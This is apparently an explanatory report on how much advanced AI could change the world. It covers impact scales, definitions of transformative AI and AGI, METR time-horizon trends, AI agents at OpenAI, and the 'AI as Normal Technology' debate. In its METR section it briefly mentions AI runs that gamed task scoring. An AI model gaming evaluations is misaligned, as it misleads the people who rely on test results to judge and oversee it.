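# How much advanced AI could change the world: the range of possible outcomes and the case for caution

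## How can the size of a technology's effect on the world be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as writing, planning, programming or proving theorems. These systems have improved quickly in recent years, and their makers expect them to keep improving. Experts disagree deeply about how much this will change the world. Some expect a useful technology that raises output a little, while others expect the largest change since people began to farm.

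*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a monthly survey of forecasts about AI, opens by contrasting sceptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who see at most a modest boost to productivity, with heads of AI companies, who talk of curing all diseases and of whole classes of jobs disappearing. Historical comparisons vary just as widely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, mention the view that even human-level AI might matter no more than the internet or the smartphone. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who thinks of AI as more profound than electricity or fire. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy has planned for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *Between Cooperation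 and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could one day function as a single evolving individual, much as two microbes once fused into the complex cell on which all multicellular life depends.

These comparisons cannot all be right, and they may not even be about the same quantity. Someone who likens AI to electricity may be thinking of how many industries will use AI, or of how long factories took to rewire.

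### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge*, Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, proposes a Technological Richter Scale, modeled on the earthquake scale that Charles Richter created in 1935. Like the original, it is logarithmic. Each level represents ten times the impact of the level below, so an invention at 9 has a hundred times the impact of one at 7. As with earthquakes, larger events are proportionally rarer, with about ten inventions at level 6 for every one at level 7. Every level therefore contributes roughly the same total impact, since ten inventions at 7 have as much combined impact as one at 8.

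*AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Silver's definitions at length. The lower levels cover things most people never notice. Level 2 is a slightly better way to brine a chicken that only one family knows, level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for, and level 5 is a hit within its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. People compare AI with technologies at higher levels.

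| Level | What Silver means by it | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year, with some effect outside its own field | Post-it notes (6.0); the VCR, or home videocassette recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7); social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruption throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
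| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them |

Forecasters have since put probabilities on these levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one such exercise and labels levels 7 to 10 the technology of the decade, the century, the millennium and the epoch.

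Silver's scale has no unit, and he has no instrument that measures a technology's impact the way a seismometer measures an earthquake's strength. If electricity has ten times the impact of credit cards, it is unclear whether the factor of ten refers to money, hours saved, lives altered or something else.

The scale leaves a lot of room for disagreement, as the example of blockchain shows. Silver puts blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, above the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thinks this is absurd. He cites an estimate from the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and compares it with the total market value of all cryptocurrency, about $2 trillion. He also ran a poll comparing blockchain with various level-6 inventions, and blockchain lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Both pieces of evidence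 are weak, since the first compares a value of time with an asset price and the second is a poll of one blogger's followers. But if careful people can differ by most of a level (close to a factor of ten) about a technology that already exists, the decimal point in a forecast about AI should be given little weight.

Silver ranks nuclear weapons at 9 on expected value, meaning the size of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. He concedes that their effect on daily life is not obvious to someone who lives under a superpower's protection. Fire and the wheel are also at level 9, but for what people did with them. The scale therefore mixes effects that have happened with effects that might. This matters a lot for AI, because a technology that carries some risk of catastrophe could score very high on expected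 value even if ordinary life had hardly changed.

Each level also covers a wide range, with a factor of about eight between 8.0 and 8.9. Silver lists the internet and electricity together, but electricity easily beat the internet when thezvi compared the two. Predicting that AI will be like the internet may therefore be quite different from predicting that it will be like electricity, even though AI would be an 8 in either case.

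### Transformative AI and its grades

An older concept from economics is the general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy and which prompts further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) uses a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, in which the technology starts with much room for improvement, ends up in wide use for many purposes, and has many spillovers, or effects outside the place where people first apply it. Steam engines, electric motors, semiconductors and computers all qualify. Productivity gains often come late, after people have made the many complementary inventions the technology needs.

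Open Philanthropy had something bigger in mind when it began to write about "transformative AI" in 2016. It defines the term as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. In its experience most readers take this for something much smaller. Part of the reason may be that business writers speak of a coming "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar and usually means far less. To show the intended size, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution dwarfs everything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. (The agricultural revolution is missing because it mostly happened before anyone kept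 records.)

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the word "transformative" covers too much, so they split it into grades. All the grades require what they call practically irreversible change, meaning that no group, whatever its will, knowledge and resources, could undo the change once it has happened. For example, taking electricity away now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that it would very likely kill a huge number of people. The grades differ first in how broad the change is and then in how extreme it is.

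- *Narrowly transformative* AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think wider use of existing AI for surveillance or in autonomous weapons could already do this.
- *Transformative* AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in economic productivity is the main sign of it.
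- *Radically transformative* AI is as broad as that and also extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for an effect as large as electricity's. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for a larger effect, which matches the top grade on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. From here on, this report uses the term in Open Philanthropy's sense.

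The three grades also order technologies differently from Silver's scale. Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9 and electricity an 8, but the grades place electricity higher because a technology needs breadth to rise above the lowest grade, and nuclear weapons affected only a few domains. Neither ranking is a mistake. Silver's gives weight to the worst that could happen, while the grades give weight to how much of life has changed, and no single number can measure both.

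The Industrial Revolution is also hard to place in a ranking of technologies because it was not itself a technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians do not agree that the steam engine, or any other single invention, brought it about; it came from a cluster of inventions combined with social conditions. They suggest that AI may be unusual because it is more a method that yields many inventions, from language processing to robotics, than a single invention. If so, AI and the Industrial Revolution are similar enough in kind to compare, but that similarity does not show that AI's effects will be as large.

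### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability, and either the effect or the ability could occur without the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that many separate AI services, none as generally capable as a person, could together do most economically relevant work and so bring about radical change. Genewein and colleagues mention a view on which AGI arrives but matters no more than the smartphone, and that view is at least coherent.

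AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but how capable that makes it depends largely on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues choose the median person, so their AGI is about as intelligent as an ordinary human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will be superhuman at many things, because today's models already are and lack only generality.

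The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar when it asked its panel for dates. Its AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, with performance in 2025 as the standard. Running it may cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs. (A footnote to the same post has yet another wording, under which the system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

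These thresholds are far apart. The median adult has never drafted a merger agreement or audited a company, so a system at the median could in principle be useless for either task, while the Institute's system has to outperform a lawyer who is better than nine in ten lawyers. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks would lie between their AGI and their superintelligence, and would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They would therefore place the Institute's AGI well past their own.

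The forecasting site Metaculus uses a third definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do remote office jobs or help with research and still fail. It does not require the ability to pursue a goal over a long period or have new scientific insights, so a system could also pass and be unable to do most remote jobs. Two forecasters using different definitions could agree about every AI system of the next thirty years and still give dates for "AGI" that are many years apart.

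Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across almost all tasks. Genewein and colleagues compare it with a large, well-organised group rather than the best individual. In virtually any field, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues also warn that physical and mathematical limits would constrain even a superintelligence, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

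### Size, speed and value

People often argue about how much AI will change the world when they actually disagree about how soon the change will come or whether it is desirable. Agriculture is a good example for separating these three questions.

The agricultural revolution indisputably had a large effect, since it turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations. It was also extremely slow. Farming reached Britain roughly five thousand years after people in the Middle East began to grow cereals, so most people who lived through the revolution could not have noticed it. Farming may have left early farmers worse off, even though it fed more people and greatly benefited their distant descendants. Skeletons from many early farming villages show worse teeth and more signs of poor nutrition than those of earlier foragers, though the pattern varies by region and archaeologists still argue over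 it.

At least two speeds matter with AI: the speed of invention and the speed of diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into actual use. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a sudden leap in ability inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build up expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. An estimate of AI's effect can be very high on size but cautious on speed. One Second Thoughts essay, for example, finds a strong case for AI at level 10 on Silver's scale within fifty years but discounts claims that it will revolutionise the world in the next few.

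AI could also cause a change whose size has precedent but whose pace is new. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that AI could have as large an effect as electricity in much less time, because it plugs into information technology that people already have. Entrepreneurs might then not find new uses for displaced workers as quickly as they did in the past. Some of the difficulty that people associate with a very large change may come from a smaller one that happens too fast.

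A change may become inevitable before people feel it. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most of them had not yet happened. Similarly, developments in AI over a few decades could determine an outcome that takes much longer to affect people's income or health. A small measured effect today is therefore weaker evidence of a small final effect than it seems.

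Value is the easiest of the three to include without noticing, because measures of size often sound like measures of progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, compare the Industrial Revolution with the previous four thousand years by plotting economic output and war-making capacity. Following the historian Ian Morris, they treat war-making capacity as a long-run measure of human progress. It rose enormously, but few people would call that a benefit in itself.

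Silver separates the size of a change from its value by charting good and bad outcomes at each level. His chart splits level 10 evenly between the two, but thezvi thinks the odds there are worse. He also complains that most people who tell him AI will turn out fine are expecting a change of around level 8, not 10, and he would like them to say so. That would be a real improvement, because even a strong argument that AI will stall at the level of the internet is not evidence about how a level-10 change would go.

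## How fast is AI progressing, and what has it changed so far?

The best-known evidence that AI is improving quickly is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots the length of the tasks that each new model can do, and the line has climbed steeply since 2019. The effects of AI on work look less dramatic. Some of the most detailed figures come from inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, where AI systems still fail at much of the work that the chart might lead people to expect of them.

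### How METR measures progress

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays people to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and checks for runs in which the system gamed the scoring. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time $t$:

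$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

Here $a$ reflects how capable the system is, and $b$ reflects how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, which is $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$. If $b$ stays about the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same pace, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

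The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so two hours is what a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knows the project might need much less.

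### The trend since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The table gives these for five models, followed by the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the February estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
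|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(METR corrected a modelling error in March 2026, so its current values for the first five models differ somewhat from these.)

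The estimated rate of progress depends a lot on the starting year. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, and the fastest by about 17. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours. Two more years at the slowest rate would raise that to about 160 hours, or a working month, while the fastest rate would raise it to about 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years.

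The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the new one gave 131 days, about a fifth shorter, even though the two estimates cover mostly the same models. On the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

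METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted the task or none succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This partly answers Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, because a biased sample could make all the horizons wrong without changing how fast they grow. But the doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have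 the data to test for that.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, some of the early progress after GPT-4 was less impressive than it looks on the chart, and progress since early 2025 has been more impressive.

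### When the tasks become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. METR's tasks neared saturation quickly. METR published its first horizons in March 2025, and by January 2026 it had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

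METR can find the upper limit of what a system can do only if the system fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human data is also weakest for the long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

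That reading of the acceleration is fair, but noise in the last few points is not a good reason to discard the whole trend. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, even though she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Even the lower end of that model's interval is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon.

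METR has since tried to raise the ceiling with a new round of evaluations, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

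A difference like this is to be expected from how developers train the models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a reward for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm and people may disagree about what counts as success.

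### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, works around the saturation of single tests by combining results from many benchmarks to place models on a common scale. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

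Points on this index are hard to interpret on their own, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb: among the models METR has measured, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, about every 3.7 months. Both figures fall between METR's fastest and slowest estimates. This suggests that progress continued after METR's tasks became too easy to show it, although the confirmation is not fully independent because the rule comes from METR's own data.

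Anthropic's version of the index has risen even faster, at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier pace since October 2025, according to a METR investigation quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### What AI does in real work

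If AI has large effects on any kind of work, they are likely to appear at AI companies, whose staff know the systems well and can use the newest ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) finish real research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
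|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varies widely with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of the time at launching it and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These figures are better measures of how much researchers use and like the agents than of how much more they achieve with them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's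 measures of research activity have also risen, but that this does not establish that science is moving faster.

Naam finds a large gap between these results and the benchmarks. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart and the Epoch index would predict horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

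Progress looks much slower when measured at an 80% success rate than at 50%. A rough calculation applies METR's formula to OpenAI's table, taking the middle of each band as the task length. It puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks at about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates are weak because each month's curve rests on only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern would explain how both sides can point to real evidence, since OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

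OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. The success rates understate the progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

### Why real work lags behind the benchmarks

Slow adoption and delayed official statistics are common explanations for why an impressive technology has had modest effects. Both may apply to the wider economy, but neither can explain much of the gap inside OpenAI. Its researchers went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day, and by mid-October more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI also takes its figures from its own records within weeks, so they don't depend on slow national surveys. The agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two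 to four hours.

A better explanation is that benchmark tasks are easier than real tasks of the same stated length. Part of the difference comes from whom METR times. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than those people. If so, a task that counts as ten hours on METR's chart might count as one hour at OpenAI, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

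The remainder could come from the tidiness of the tasks. Witkin lists several differences from real work that METR has acknowledged: a computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes the same weakness in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

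Human review is another limit, and it grows as agents do more. According to TechRadar, agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If checking took a tenth as long as the agent spent on the work, a researcher who received 5.7 days of agent work each day would spend more than half the day checking it. That researcher would benefit much more from more reliable agents than from additional ones.

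### From today's trend to the eventual effect

The size of AI's eventual effect depends partly on why this gap exists. If AI's performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by a constant factor, the gap delays the effect but doesn't reduce it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and at one doubling every 131 days AI would close it in less than two years. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so his argument depends on the gap widening. If he is right that it will, or if AI's judgment and reliability improve much more slowly than its coding, AI could pass every test that a computer can score and still leave people with a large share of the work.

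Recent progress is strong evidence that AI has not stopped improving, but it is compatible with an eventual effect on the scale of the internet and with one that is far larger. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data well and sees no sign of a slowdown. But it also notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages, and that tiny differences in the early data can imply very different ceilings. The data also come almost entirely from software and AI research. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a system that can do a day's programming might manage only a few minutes of some other job.

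## What if AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology?

The best-known case for expecting AI to change the world gradually is *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It rests on the difference between what a system can do and what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

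The claim that AI is a normal technology is more about speed and control than about size. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A change that large would meet Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. He still considers AI normal because he expects the change to take decades and people to stay in charge throughout.

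The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a separate argument about the size of AI's effect. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. A person could accept either argument without the other. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effect on labour to be towards the high end of the range of economists' expectations.

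### Four stages from invention to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which an invention affects society into four stages that proceed at different speeds. The table follows the software example from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example in software | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
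| Products and applications | AI code editors | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | A capability is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and they worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

METR's time horizons measure only the first stage. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI agents early. He speculates that if agents could write ten million lines of sound code, billions of people would have less reason to use the same program, and companies might build their own software instead of buying it. The software industry would then have to reorganise itself, which would not happen just because models improved.

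Suppose a new capability takes two years to develop, three more to turn into good products, five for people to adopt, and twenty for firms and laws to adapt to. Making the first stage instantaneous would shorten the process from thirty years to twenty-eight. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not regard rapid progress in AI methods as evidence against their view. When interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people, they replied that a disappointing product was not a reason to agree with them.

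The arithmetic assumes that better AI leaves the later stages as slow as before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the much faster scenario AI 2027, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects sufficiently capable AI to help retrofit factories and influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

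That example is good evidence that institutions can leave an obvious improvement undone for decades. It is weaker evidence that they would be as slow to adopt a technology already used by competitors or hostile states, because delay would then put them at a disadvantage that air traffic controllers do not face.

### How electricity changed the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's model case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. When practical electric motors became available in the 1880s, many owners gained little because they swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts.

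According to David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. That share took roughly two more decades to reach half, and the surge in factory productivity came in the 1920s. By then owners had learned to put a separate motor on each machine. This let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line practical. Narayanan adds that owners also had to train and hire workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws. He says the whole process took 40 years and expects AI to need something similar. AI companies often promise a "drop-in" replacement for human workers, which Narayanan compares to the mistake factory owners made in the 1880s, when they treated electric motors as drop-in replacements for their steam engines.

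However, forty years may be too long an estimate for AI. Research published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2025) finds that computing and communications technology raised productivity faster and by more than steam did in its early years, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies. Electricity also needed power stations, wiring and often new buildings, while most people can already use an AI system on a device they own.

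Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access is now immediate, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because getting access was never the slow part. They cite OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Users had to select them from a menu, and use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the model automatically. The example also shows that a product change can quickly remove a barrier to adoption. The history of electrification is strong evidence that reorganisation can take longer than invention, but it gives little guidance on whether reorganising around AI will take forty years or ten.

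### Why high-stakes uses move slowly

People also adopt a technology slowly where its mistakes would do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old and simple enough to inspect. More complex tools can fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Epic, a health-records company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

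The danger of mistakes also limits how fast an AI system can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for the road before it could collect the experience needed to improve the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people.

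The AI Futures Project thinks "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to buy it, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

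Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count many harmless uses. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. These surveys used different questions, and none measured how often a doctor changed a treatment because of what the AI wrote. The figures are enough to reject the idea that professionals are waiting for official approval to use AI, but they don't show that professionals have handed over the decisions.

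The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters, so its argument does not depend on adoption by doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a serious gap, because an army that fears falling behind its enemy may accept risks that no hospital would.

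The two sides also disagree about whether learning has to be slow. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns little from each example, a limitation future systems may not have. A reader commenting on the post objects that new drivers may be reusing skills they already have, so their speed may not come from learning efficiently. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about driving, learning from fewer examples does not remove every delay. A system that needed only fifty patients to judge a drug would still have to wait five years to observe its five-year effects.

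### Intelligence, tools and power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a more intelligent system would be proportionally more powerful, where power means the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people's power comes mainly from tools and accumulated knowledge rather than from an innate biological ability that a smarter machine could simply exceed. People who master AI as a tool also become more capable.

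They therefore expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, unlike in chess, where fast calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In their view, chance makes some forecasting error unavoidable, and good teams are already close to that minimum. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

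The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of forecasting ability should lie at the level of today's best people. Forecasting has improved within living memory, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified people who were unusually good at it, and later through better ways of combining forecasts. Someone looking for the human limit in 1980 would probably have picked professional pundits. The group also dismisses the objection that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, arguing that size has the same problem and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

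Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never meant a fixed limit. Better polling lowers it, for example, and people can use AI to become better forecasters. But letting people use AI makes their prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best available AI, AI working alone can win only when the people add nothing or make the result worse. A clearer test would compare AI with a team that has only the simple tools in the original prediction.

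The prediction about persuasion is hard to test for a different reason. An AI system might win more debates than a champion debater, or raise more money for charity than a professional fundraiser, without refuting the prediction, because the people it persuaded may not have acted against their own interests.

### What has happened to software engineers

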